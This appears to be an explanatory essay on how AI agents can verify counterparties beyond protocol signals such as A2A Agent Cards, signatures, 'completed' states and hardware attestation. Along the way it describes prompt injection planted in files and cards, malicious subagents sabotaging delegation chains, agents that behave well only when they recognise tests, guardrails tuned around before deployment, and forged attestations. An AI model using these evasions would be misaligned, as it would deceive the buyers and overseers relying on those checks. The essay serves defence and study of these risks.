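# When AI agents should check their counterparties directly instead of trusting protocol signals

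## What a protocol signal says and what a direct check adds

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, distinguish agents from chatbots by their tools, which let an agent call other programs, write files or commit code, and so change things outside the conversation. One of their examples is Stripe, a payments company that merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review.

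An agent acts for a person or an organisation, its principal. It deals with a counterparty, either another agent or a human, whose actions it does not control. This resembles what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone gives a task to a party that has its own aims and may withhold information or serve itself. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users. They expect this to change as agents come to work for many different people and firms, whose objectives the other side does not know.

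Tomašev and colleagues sketch a market in which an agent advertises a task, other agents or people bid for it, and the winning bid becomes a contract that withholds payment until someone has verified the work. Much of this is still a proposal, but the underlying messaging exists. The most prominent standard is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that more than 150 organisations now support it. A client agent reads the remote agent's Agent Card (a machine-readable description of its address, skills and login requirements), sends a message, and follows the resulting task until the remote agent marks it "completed" and returns the output. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan.

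The card and the "completed" message are both protocol signals. A protocol signal is any message a protocol defines that vouches for a counterparty's identity, state or conduct; certificates and login handshakes are others. A direct check is an observation or test of the counterparty's conduct, or of its result, that does not depend on the counterparty's own statement. (The vocabulary in this field can mislead. Tomašev and colleagues use "direct monitoring" for asking a hired agent for status updates, which only collects more signals. Their "indirect monitoring", such as watching a shared database for changes, is a direct check.)

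### A $40 job

Suppose a buyer's agent pays a remote agent $40 to merge duplicate entries and fix malformed addresses in a customer file. The remote agent must delete its own copy after returning the cleaned file. The buyer's agent receives a file and a single "completed" message that covers both the cleaning and the deletion.

The buyer's agent can easily inspect the cleaning by counting the remaining duplicates and comparing the entries with the original. Before it sends the file, it can also plant a few duplicates and broken addresses whose correct form it knows. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, calls a task with a known answer a challenge, or canary.

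The deletion leaves the buyer's agent with nothing to inspect. If the agent asks for the old file and gets an error, the copy may be gone, or the remote agent may have kept it and declined to hand it over. Other copies may remain in a log, a backup or a subcontractor's storage, none of which the client can inspect through A2A. The buyer's one remaining test would be to plant a fictitious customer whose email address only the buyer reads. A sales message to that address would show that the record had leaked, though possibly before the deletion rather than because of a failure to delete. Receiving no message would show almost nothing, since an operator can keep a file for years without writing to anyone in it.

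Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until every piece can be checked with an available test, a rule they call contract-first decomposition. Splitting helps here because it stops the buyer from treating a well-cleaned file as evidence of the deletion, but it doesn't make the deletion any easier to observe. For work that is hard to observe, they see two options, which are to use a counterparty who already deserves a good deal of trust or to accept expensive oversight.

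### Five questions under one label

Software and people tend to label a remote agent "trusted" or "verified" without checking further. The label combines five questions into one, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the next.

| Question | Usual signal | Possible direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | A certificate or a signed Agent Card | Send a fresh random number and see whether the agent can sign it with the right private key |
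| What software is it running? | A declared model name, or remote attestation (signed evidence from hardware about which program is running on a distant machine) | Run the declared model on the same inputs and compare the outputs |
| What may it do? | An access token or a signed payment mandate | Look up the current permission with the organisation that granted it |
| What does it say it did? | A "completed" message or a signed receipt | Match the receipt against one's own record of the task and of the file received |
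| What is in fact the case? | Usually none, so the "completed" message stands in | Inspect the file, and look for surviving copies wherever one can look |

The first question, who is answering, has the most mature answers. In *AgentDID* (2026), a scheme for agents to authenticate one another, the verifying agent issues a challenge, and the other must respond to it and present its credentials. An impostor who has copied a public Agent Card fails because the card does not contain the private key. This check establishes very little beyond identity. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that web certificates authenticate domains, not conduct. A registered agent may not even offer a working service. The same paper studied ERC-8004, a blockchain system in which anyone can register an agent, on three chains, and found that only 3%, 4% and 15% of the registered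 agents had a valid registration file with at least one live service behind it.

The question "What software is it running?" covers several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model (the trained weights), the agent (the model plus its instructions and tools), the workload (the particular running process) and the authority that someone has delegated to it. Each comes with its own kind of document. The same weights can behave differently under different instructions, so even a correct model name is not enough to predict how the agent will behave. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a check that needs no special hardware, in which the verifier re-runs the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. The result is a probability, not proof, and it improves as the verifier pays for more runs. The verifier also needs access to the declared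 model, which a buyer of a $40 service may not have.

Information about what an agent is permitted to do goes out of date faster than information about who it is. Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses a user's consent as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, but the signature can still be valid after other purchases have used up the budget. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that each time a system relies on an agent's authority, it also check the organisation's current record of who may do what and reserve the amount against any spending limit. In the file-cleaning job, the remote agent has reason to check whether the buyer's agent may spend $40, and the buyer should check whether the remote agent's operator allows it to take in personal data.

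People most often confuse the fourth and fifth questions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests linking every claim of service to an endpoint and a signed delivery receipt. Such a receipt is useful because the operator cannot easily deny later that its agent reported the deletion, but what the agent reported can still be false. The same limit applies to much more ambitious designs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an architecture for agents that work across company boundaries, has four aims: every request comes from a known agent, every action is allowed, every agent runs its approved setup, and every action is traceable afterwards. These aims correspond closely to the first four questions. A network could meet all of them and still return a customer file full of wrong addresses.

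### The end-to-end argument

Computer scientists met this problem long before there were AI agents to hire. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked which layer of a networked system should be responsible for reliability, and worked through the transfer of a file from computer A to computer B. The transfer has five steps:

1. A program on A reads the file from disk.
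2. The program hands the file to the communication system, which splits it into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. Software on B takes the data out of the packets and passes it to B's half of the transfer program.
5. That program writes the file to B's disk.

The transfer can go wrong at nearly every step. The disk on A may return bad data, the software may copy data incorrectly, or a processor or memory chip may make an error. The network may lose, alter or duplicate packets, and either machine may crash partway through.

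Making the network perfectly reliable would prevent lost and damaged packets but leave every other threat in place, so a careful transfer program would still have to test the whole result. Saltzer and colleagues recommend that B read the finished file back from its own disk, recompute a checksum (a short number calculated from the contents) and send it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. With this test in place, a more reliable network reduces how often the transfer is retried but doesn't affect whether the final file is correct.

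"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at M.I.T. that checked packets on each hop between gateways, the machines that join one local network to another. Programmers who knew about the checks assumed that their data was safe, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings. The network's checks had correctly shown that packets crossed each link undamaged, but they did not show that the files were intact.

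Delivery receipts fail in the same way. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message, but this was of little use to applications. They needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and only the receiving application could report that.

The agent case is harder than the 1984 file-transfer example because the counterparty may have a reason to lie. Both halves of the file-transfer program serve the same goal, so when B reports a checksum, A only has to worry about faults. A hired agent's "completed" message is the "I did it" that Saltzer and colleagues wanted, but it comes from a counterparty who gets paid for sending it. The buyer's agent must therefore inspect the returned file itself, because the remote agent's report of its own inspection can't replace that check. Mittal similarly argues that a protocol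 layer in an agent network can carry evidence about reliability, but only the endpoints, ultimately the application and its owners, can determine whether an answer is right.

The lower layers are still useful, and Saltzer and colleagues say it would be too simple to conclude otherwise. Their example is a network that drops one packet in a hundred. If a file needs 100 packets and one loss spoils the whole attempt, the chance of a clean transfer is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the program needs between two and three attempts on average. With 500 packets, the chance falls below 1% and the average rises to about 150 attempts. A modest amount of reliability in the lower layers, well short of perfection, avoids nearly all of those retries.

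Signals between agents are useful in the same way. A buyer's agent that uses them to filter out impostors and dead addresses before hiring anyone will have fewer bad files to send back. The benefit is larger when agents work in a chain. Mittal calculates that three agents in a row, each right 85% of the time, produce a correct final result only about 61% of the time if their errors are independent. Quick screening at each step raises that figure, but the buyer still has to check the work it receives.

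Saltzer and colleagues add that the argument is "not an absolute rule" and that applying it requires care in identifying the ends. In a live telephone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so the network should put speed ahead of perfect sound. Accuracy matters more for a recorded message because the listener can't ask for a repeat. The end is also ambiguous for the customer file. If the principal wants a tidy database, the buyer's agent can finish the check by reading the file. If the principal wants letters to reach customers, the endpoint is the letterbox, and reading the file won't catch a well-formed address on a street that doesn't exist.

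### Three ways a signal can be false

The remote agent's report that it has deleted its copy could be wrong for several reasons. The operator may have kept the file to sell it. The agent may have erased its working copy but overlooked a second one in the logs. Or the deletion may have been complete at the time, but a technician restored an old backup containing the file a week later. The buyer's agent sees the same message in all three cases. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the opacity of current delegation makes it hard to tell incompetence from malice, which matters because the checks that catch one can miss the other.

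To detect deceit, an agent needs evidence from a source the counterparty does not control and tests the counterparty cannot recognise. An operator who can spot a test job can run it on a good model and run the paid work on a cheap one. The duplicates planted in the customer file therefore have to look like the ones already there.

Direct checks can catch honest errors as well as cheating. Mittal describes a planning agent that hires another to summarise the contract clauses that settle who compensates whom. The hired agent runs on a smaller model, confuses the parties, and returns a fluent summary with no error message or sign of doubt. Mittal calls this fault "confident-wrong". The argument is conceptual and not based on measurements of a live network, but many users of language models will have seen this kind of error. Penalties for lying do little to prevent it, since the agent is not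 lying, and asking the agent how sure it is helps little because language models judge their own competence poorly. A test with known answers works well, and in this case the buyer can announce it openly.

A signal can be accurate when issued and become outdated later. Hsu and colleagues propose that any claim about an agent's reliability should carry an expiry date and a list of events that cancel it, such as a new model version, added tools or wider credentials. That works for changes that somebody reports. But if a provider replaces the model without telling anyone and leaves the description unchanged, only a repeated test will reveal it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a quicker change, in which text planted in the material an agent reads takes over its behaviour mid-task while its credentials stay valid. A notes field in the customer file could hold such text. The certificate would still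 pass if the buyer checked it again, so the buyer would have to examine what the agent did after reading the file.

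## Agent Cards, signatures and task states in agent-to-agent protocols

Before the buyer's agent can send its customer file, it has to find a remote agent, check that the address is genuine, log in and open a task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, version 1.0, describes these steps. All the statements in these steps are ones a party makes about itself, except for the web certificate and, in some set-ups, the login token.

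### One exchange, step by step

The buyer's agent starts by downloading the Agent Card, usually from a fixed path on the operator's web domain, though it may also get the card from a registry or its own configuration. The card must include a name, a description, a version number, the addresses that accept requests, the file types the agent takes and returns, and a list of skills. The operator writes all of this, so the card alone gives the buyer only the operator's claims about the agent. The A2A specification calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" and has no field for how often the agent succeeds at it. Mittal finds the same gap in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Both formats tell a caller how to make a request, but neither has a field for the evidence behind a success rate or the date when that rate lapses.

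The card may also carry a signature, which A2A permits but does not require. To check it, the client takes these steps:

1. It removes the signature field and drops optional fields that hold only default values.
2. It puts the remaining text into a standard form, with a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that both sides compute over identical bytes.
3. It obtains the public key that the signature's header identifies.
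4. It tests the signature against the text.

A valid signature means that someone with the matching private key signed the card's exact text. The header can include a web address for the public key, but a forger can fill in that address too. The client therefore learns who signed only if it can link the key to a provider it already knows, for example through its own list of trusted keys. According to Ghumare, signing establishes the card's integrity but not the signer's identity, so the client must decide separately whether to hire the organisation behind the key.

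Authentication mostly protects the remote agent from unknown clients. A client can check the remote server's web certificate, issued by a certificate authority, to confirm which domain it has reached. The client sends its own credentials with every request, and the server must check them each time. Some operators show logged-in clients an extended card that lists more skills, but the operator writes that card too.

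The buyer's agent now sends a message containing the file and its instructions. The remote agent can reply at once or create a task, and its server generates the task's identifier. From then on, the remote agent sets the task's state. The buyer's agent can ask to cancel the task, but the server may be unable to do so.

| Task state | What the remote agent reports | What the client may infer |
|---|---|---|
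| Submitted | It has received the task | The request reached the server |
| Working | It is processing the task | Little about progress or quality |
| Input required | It needs more information | The task is waiting for the client |
| Authorisation required | It needs a credential or an approval | Somebody has to decide whether to grant it |
| Completed | It has finished successfully | The output, if any, is ready to inspect |
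| Failed, cancelled or rejected | It hit an error, stopped early or declined | The agent does not claim success, though it may have done part of the work |

Ghumare notes that an agent must not treat a task state that requests authorisation as permission, or assume that a credential it received during one interruption covers later messages on the same task. Credentials should be sent outside the A2A conversation, because every agent in a chain can read everything in that conversation.

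The client can follow the task by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open or having the server send notifications. The A2A specification warns against relying on status messages for critical information. A client that disconnects may miss some, and the remote agent chooses which to keep in the task's history. A buyer who wants a record of the deletion report should therefore save a copy when the message arrives.

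In A2A, "completed" means that the task "has finished successfully", as judged by the remote agent. The protocol has no state in which the client accepts the work. The completed state is also final, so a client that later finds errors in the work can't reply within the same task and has to open a new one that refers to it. In the specification's simplest worked example, a client asks about today's weather and receives a completed task with a forecast of sun, and the message would be identical if the agent had made up the forecast.

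### From "signed" to "reliable"

The thought that a signed card makes an agent reliable contains more steps than it seems to:

1. The signature on the card is valid.
2. So the holder of the key issued this card, and nobody has altered it since.
3. The key belongs to the organisation that the card names as the provider.
4. What that organisation wrote about its agent is true.
5. The agent that answers today is still the one the card describes.
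6. An agent with those skills will do this job properly and keep to its terms.
7. So the buyer can rely on the agent.

A valid signature on an Agent Card shows that the key holder issued the text and that nobody has changed it, unless someone has stolen the key. Confirming who owns the key requires outside evidence, which a careful client can obtain. The signature does not show that the card is accurate, because the operator signs a description of its own agent, and a false description would verify equally well.

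Even an accurate card leaves two gaps. The signature stays valid if the operator changes the model without notice. The standard card also has no field for a promise such as deleting the customer file, so the signature doesn't cover the term the buyer finds hardest to check.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix in which the distributor of each skill and the provider of each tool issue a signed credential tied to one agent's identifier, so that another agent can't use it. A client would check who issued the credential, whether it belongs to this agent, whether it is fresh and whether it fits the agent's permissions. The paper describes this design but reports no measurements. The credential would stop an agent from listing an address-cleaning package it does not hold, which is an improvement over a self-written card, but an agent that holds the package could still get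 addresses wrong.

Mittal suggests a more informative claim that gives a success rate on a named test, the model version, the conditions in which accuracy drops and an expiry date. An independent evaluator would publish enough of the test for others to rerun it. This would provide evidence about the agent's work, but only about its average performance on past tasks.

Despite these objections, there is a good case for signing agent cards. One known attack copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which clients send their tasks. A client that checks the signature against a known key will catch the change before sending anything. The *card signing* documentation for the AG2 agent framework adds that the signature still works after the card has passed through a registry or sat in a cache, whereas a web certificate covers only one connection. Signing also makes it possible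 to assign blame. If a signed card lists address repair and the agent can't do it, the buyer can show the card to a marketplace or a court as the operator's own statement.

Both points are right, and together they justify checking signatures routinely, since checking takes little effort. They show that the buyer knows whom it is dealing with and whom to complain about, but not that the agent is reliable. Blame deters an operator who has a name or a deposit to lose, but it has much less effect on one who can drop the name and start again with a new key, and none on one who sincerely believed the card. The card's description also goes into the client model's context, and Ghumare warns that it can contain text written to steer that model. A signature doesn't prevent this, so the client should treat even a signed card as untrusted input.

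### A market of unchecked cards

If Agent Cards are free to write and nobody tests them, the harm extends beyond the callers who pick bad agents. Mittal models this with George Akerlof's "market for lemons", a theory of how bad used cars drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Providers are either reliable or unreliable, and callers see only what they advertise. An unreliable provider gains when callers take it for a reliable one, and advertising costs nothing, so it copies whatever the reliable one publishes. Callers then give both the trust that the average provider deserves. A provider who spends money on becoming reliable gets no extra work for it, so providers stop spending and the average falls to the level of the worst.

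A test can reverse this if unreliable providers find it harder to pass. Suppose passing costs a reliable provider *c<sub>H</sub>* and an unreliable one *c<sub>H</sub>* + *c*. The reliable provider will take the test if *c<sub>H</sub>* is less than *g*, and the unreliable one will not take it if *c<sub>H</sub>* + *c* is more than *g*. When both conditions hold, a test result separates the two types, which an advertisement alone cannot do.

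Mittal illustrates the model with a simulation in which reliable agents are right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. At the start, half the providers have invested in reliability. When callers believe advertisements, investment falls almost to zero within a few rounds and callers end up with unreliable agents. When faking competence costs one and a half times what it gains, 58% of providers keep investing and callers get correct results close to 92% of the time. The simulation used no language models and every rate is assumed, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how common the problem is.

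The proof also fits deliberate overclaiming better than the honest overclaiming Mittal mostly has in mind, because it assumes each provider knows its own type and weighs what it would lose by pretending. An agent that sincerely overrates itself would take the test and fail, which protects the caller just as well.

Chains of agents make the difference larger. With five agents in a row, Mittal's market of believed advertisements produces a correct final result about 5% of the time, against more than 80% in the market with testing. But the second market has better agents and also a check at every hop that catches half of the errors. The same assumed numbers allow the two effects to be separated, if one supposes that errors are independent and that someone corrects each error a check catches:

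| Five agents in a row | No check at each hop | A check at each hop that catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent right 55% of the time | 5% | 28% |
| Each agent right 92% of the time | 66% | 82% |

Checking the work of poor agents helps, but the chain still fails nearly three-quarters of the time. Choosing better agents helps more, and in the model, testing before hiring brings those agents into the market. On these numbers, a buyer who can do only one kind of check should test agents before building the chain.

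### How models respond to displayed names

A buyer's agent could in principle give little weight to the name on a card. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle such labels when they act as orchestrators, agents that divide a job among subagents and act on the answers. The researchers built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios, each with a known way to cause harm, such as an add-on that deletes too much. The orchestrator could use four subagents, one with a private, risky goal and three that served the user. Each subagent could carry a label showing its model, its tier (top-end or cheaper) or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family, and the researchers could make the label false without changing the model behind it. Eight orchestrating models, running in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools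 and subagents), produced 27,826 valid runs.

The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The gap was smaller for the system's actions, which the risky answer determined in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the group of subagents changes along with the labels, so the group may account for part of these gaps. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and harness.

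False labels are what signatures are meant to prevent, so one might expect proof of identity to help. Mao and colleagues tried it with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, alongside two other remedies: hiding the labels, and forcing a check before any change to the user's files. Their scores for the harm left at the end of a run, where higher is worse, were as follows:

| Harness | No remedy | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
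|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels genuine raised harm in all three harnesses, though only trivially in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues argue that proof keeps the label in view and makes it more persuasive. This is plausible, since a subagent can have a genuine name and a bad goal. They favour hiding the labels, which improved 20 of 24 comparisons across their full set of measures but reduced final harm in only one harness. The forced check barely changed the final harm score and raised the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. Differences of a point or two mean little, because a language model did the scoring and the test covered a single orchestrator.

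The timing of the orchestrator's change of course mattered far more. When all four subagents had answered and one contradicted another, risk kept spreading in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before its first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. The results suggest that a client that reads signed cards should let ordinary software reject those with bad signatures, and should keep any "verified" badge hidden from the model that selects agents.

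### Delegation from hop to hop

The agent that wins the file-cleaning job may pass the foreign addresses to a second agent, which may pass the hardest of them to a third. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) study such chains in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent does part of the work, picks a successor and hands over the rest, so no agent sees the whole plan. The researchers gave teams of four agents puzzles whose clues were spread across the team. Teams running on gpt-6.1-sol solved 91% of the puzzles when every agent was honest. The researchers then made one agent malicious and looked at those solvable cases in which the task reached it. If that agent returned a false answer to the user, the team failed every time. If it corrupted only an intermediate result, the team failed 46% of the time, but the sabotage was harder to see.

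When each agent signs its messages, recipients can detect forged senders and altered text. But signatures alone don't show which earlier message an agent was working from, so a third party can't reconstruct the chain. Laws and colleagues fix this by including in every signed message a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The user signs the original task, its deadline and the list of agents allowed to work on it. Each recipient can then check the chain back to the user's request, and an auditor can later see if someone has removed, reordered or rewritten a step. The extra computing time is negligible compared with the time the models take.

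Of the 13 kinds of attack tested, the cryptographic checks caught four while the chain was running. The other nine passed because an agent can validly sign a false answer or a wasteful delegation. For these, the auditor gives the record to a language model and asks it to name the culprit. Across all 13, the auditor's list of suspects included the guilty agent 98% of the time. Its precision was 83%, mainly because a broken link in the chain implicates the agents at both ends. Corrupted intermediate results were the hardest to trace, with 83% of culprits found.

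These figures are good evidence that linked signatures make it possible to assign blame, but much weaker evidence that anyone would notice the problem. The researchers tell the language-model auditor that an attack has taken place and ask it who was responsible, so the 98% does not measure how often it would detect an attack unprompted or accuse someone in an honest chain. They also assume that malicious agents do not work together. A buyer would still need to find the bad addresses before calling in the auditor.

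### Probing an agent against its card

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a direct check on the card itself. AgentTrust, an open-source tool from the software company, reads an agent's card, writes test requests from it, sends them and examines what the agent does. Red Hat's example is an agent whose only declared skill is looking up current weather. AgentTrust sends it three kinds of request:

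- requests within the declared skill, such as the weather in Paris;
- requests clearly outside it, such as scheduling a meeting;
- near misses, such as how much snow Boston had last winter, which sounds like weather but needs historical records.

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well the agent kept to its declared scope. If the tester can see inside the running agent, AgentTrust also reads the tool trace, a record of which tools the agent called. It can't match this trace directly against the card, because the card lists skills, not tools. Instead, it collects the tools the agent uses on requests within its scope and uses the judging model to check whether each one fits a declared skill.

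The trace can lower an agent's score even when the text of its reply is good. If the agent politely declines to schedule the meeting but calls an undeclared tool before it replies, its whole trust score drops to zero, although the text alone would score well. If it uses its weather tool on a question about hiking trails, it loses half its score for that request. If it answers a question about Tokyo's weather from the model's memory, without calling the weather tool, that request scores zero. This last rule would catch the invented forecast, which an A2A "completed" message does not reveal.

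Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near-miss requests, which share words with a real skill. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the method's performance is harder to assess than the method itself.

The trace is the most useful part of AgentTrust's method, but an outside buyer is least likely to have it. Through A2A, the buyer of a $40 job sees only the replies, so an agent that politely refuses but makes a hidden tool call appears to have behaved properly. The operator could supply the trace, but the buyer would still be relying on the counterparty's word, because the operator produces and controls that record. AgentTrust therefore suits a company auditing its own agents, or a marketplace that can insist on running the agents itself.

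AgentTrust also tests whether an agent stays within its declared scope, which is different from whether its answers are right. An address-cleaning agent could call the proper tool, keep to its subject and still return the wrong postcode. Red Hat acknowledges other limits. The tool handles only single exchanges, so it won't detect misconduct that appears late in a long task. An agent with dozens of tools may never use the rarely needed ones during a test, and the judging model may share the blind spots of the agent it judges.

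An agent that behaves well because it recognises a test is harder to catch. AgentTrust writes its test requests from the agent's public card, so an operator could produce similar ones and learn what they look like. The attackers that Laws and colleagues consider may change their behaviour with the situation, and passed probes don't rule that out. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of ordinary jobs, and a probe detects any misconduct that occurs during it. If the agent can't tell probes from real work, 20 independent probes have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises nine probes in ten and behaves perfectly on those, the chance falls to 18%, and if it recognises all of them, the chance is zero however many probes are run.

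A buyer can therefore learn more by disguising tests, like the duplicates planted in the customer file, than by sending more of them. The buyer can also vary the timing and base the requests on past jobs instead of on the Agent Card. These tests take more effort to prepare, and they check only the work the agent returns.

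## Remote attestation: what hardware evidence proves about a distant agent

A buyer usually has only the operator's word for what a remote agent ran. Remote attestation provides evidence signed by the hardware instead. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that keeps its code and data out of reach of the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The TEE can sign a statement about the program inside it, using a key that the operator should not be able to access. Phones use TEEs to protect cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

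*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier compares that evidence with the values it expects, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. In the file-cleaning job, the remote agent's machine is the attester and the buyer's agent is the relying party. The buyer's agent can also act as the verifier or hand that work to an outside service. It also depends on an endorser, usually the chip maker, who vouches for the hardware's keys, and on whoever supplies the expected measurement of the approved program.

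Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is the relying party's choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system. Attestation gives evidence about trustworthiness only for the parts that somebody measured. They write of systems "in a good state (for some value of 'good')", and the verifier's policy has to define what counts as good.

### How an attestation works

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the procedure for a public program *f* that takes a public input *x* and, if needed, a secret input *s*, and returns an output *r*:

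1. The TEE loads *f* into its protected area, called an enclave, and computes a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the program.
2. The program runs and produces *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
3. The program computes a commitment *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and asks the TEE for an attestation document.
4. The TEE puts *m* and *d* into the document and signs it. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker or cloud provider.
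5. The relying party checks that the chain leads to a maker it trusts, that *m* matches the hash of the published program, and that *d* matches the input it sent and the output it received.

The signature shows only that some program ran on a genuine chip. Without *d*, the operator could run the approved program once and attach the document to any answer. The relying party can trust *d* only because the published code of *f* computes it. A different program could put any number there, so the relying party also has to check *m*.

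The relying party also needs to know that the document is fresh. If the buyer's agent puts a new random number into *x*, an old document can't match the new request. Jin and colleagues generate a document for every input, but they allow a simpler version in which *d* covers only the output. A buyer who accepts that version could receive an old answer with the valid document that was generated for it.

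Attestation can help even with the deletion of the customer file, which a buyer otherwise has almost no way to observe. Birkholz and colleagues describe systems that release confidential data only to a machine that has passed attestation. The buyer could read the program's code to confirm that it stores nothing and sends the result only to the buyer, then encrypt the file so that only the measured program can open it. The operator would never hold a readable copy that needed deleting. For this to work, the program must be public, the whole job must stay inside the enclave, and the owner of the hardware must be unable to extract its secrets. Many agents fail at least one of these conditions.

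### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is software that screens an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. A developer can advertise a guardrail but skip or weaken it, and a user who reaches the agent through a chat service would not know. Most developers will not publish the whole agent to prove that the guardrail runs as advertised, because the agent's instructions are their trade secret.

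Jin and colleagues solve this by measuring only part of the system. The public program *f* contains the guardrail and passes all the agent's traffic through it. The developer's agent is loaded afterwards as the secret input *s*, so *m* covers the guardrail but not the agent. The user sees the guardrail's code, the question, the answer and the attestation document, while the agent's instructions stay private.

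The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims on the web. To test the system, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the attestation document in a hundred, and the answer, after the program had committed to it, in another hundred. Every altered run failed verification. These tests confirm that the implementation works, but they don't cover a developer who leaves the guardrail intact and looks for a way past it.

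| | Ordinary server | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the answer, content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Writing the answer, factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |
| Producing the document | – | 98 ms | – |
| Verifying the document | – | 5 ms | – |
| Server, per hour | $0.0104 | $0.192 | 18.5 times |

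The counterparty bears nearly all of this overhead, since the user spends only 5 milliseconds on verification. The enclave must hold the guardrail and everything it needs in memory, which requires a larger server that would cost about $138 to run all month instead of $7.50. A busy service could afford that, but it is hard to justify for one that sells a few $40 jobs.

The guardrail's accuracy is the first limit on how useful the proof is. Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test, so about 46 of every 100 unsafe items would pass, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had examined it. Of the content it flagged, 59% was unsafe, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two rates) of 0.56.

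*m* is only meaningful if the guardrail is public, so a dishonest developer can test against a private copy until harmful answers get through, rather than relying on chance. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents its proof alongside false advice. They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and suggest limiting the secret part to plain instructions that can't execute.

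The experimental set-up has another gap because all the model calls, including those to Llama Guard, went to outside services. The attestation therefore shows that the program sent the text out for classification and used the reply, but not that the outside service ran the real classifier. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust that service.

Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety. It still helps somewhat, because a developer now has to defeat the guardrail instead of just switching it off, and users can prefer agents with better guardrails. How much it helps depends on the guardrail. Few users can judge one from its code, so Jin and colleagues want researchers and the wider community to agree on which ones are good enough to require.

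### When the counterparty owns the machine

All of this assumes the operator can't obtain the hardware's signing key. In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an operator with physical access to the machine can obtain it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the first attack, WireTap, extracted the attestation key from a server using SGX, one of Intel's TEEs, in less than 45 minutes with under $1,000 of equipment. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the work to newer Intel and AMD servers at the same cost. Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

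The Intel machines in these experiments had the status "fully trusted". An attacker with a key from one of them can sign any measurement. A relying party could then follow the procedure correctly and see every check pass, even though the program it is dealing with never ran in a TEE.

The researchers demonstrated this on working systems. On Crust, a storage network, they showed that an operator could fake the proofs of storing data. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, by using an attestation from a different computer while their own workload ran with no protection.

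Small jobs are also at risk, because the operator pays for the equipment once and can reuse the key. If cheating saves $5 a job, $1,000 of equipment pays for itself after 200 jobs. An attestation from a counterparty who owns the machine and has a reason to cheat is therefore not much better than a signed promise. Attestation still rules out operators who are careless or lack the skill or nerve to cheat this way, and it catches an outsider who has changed the software without touching the hardware.

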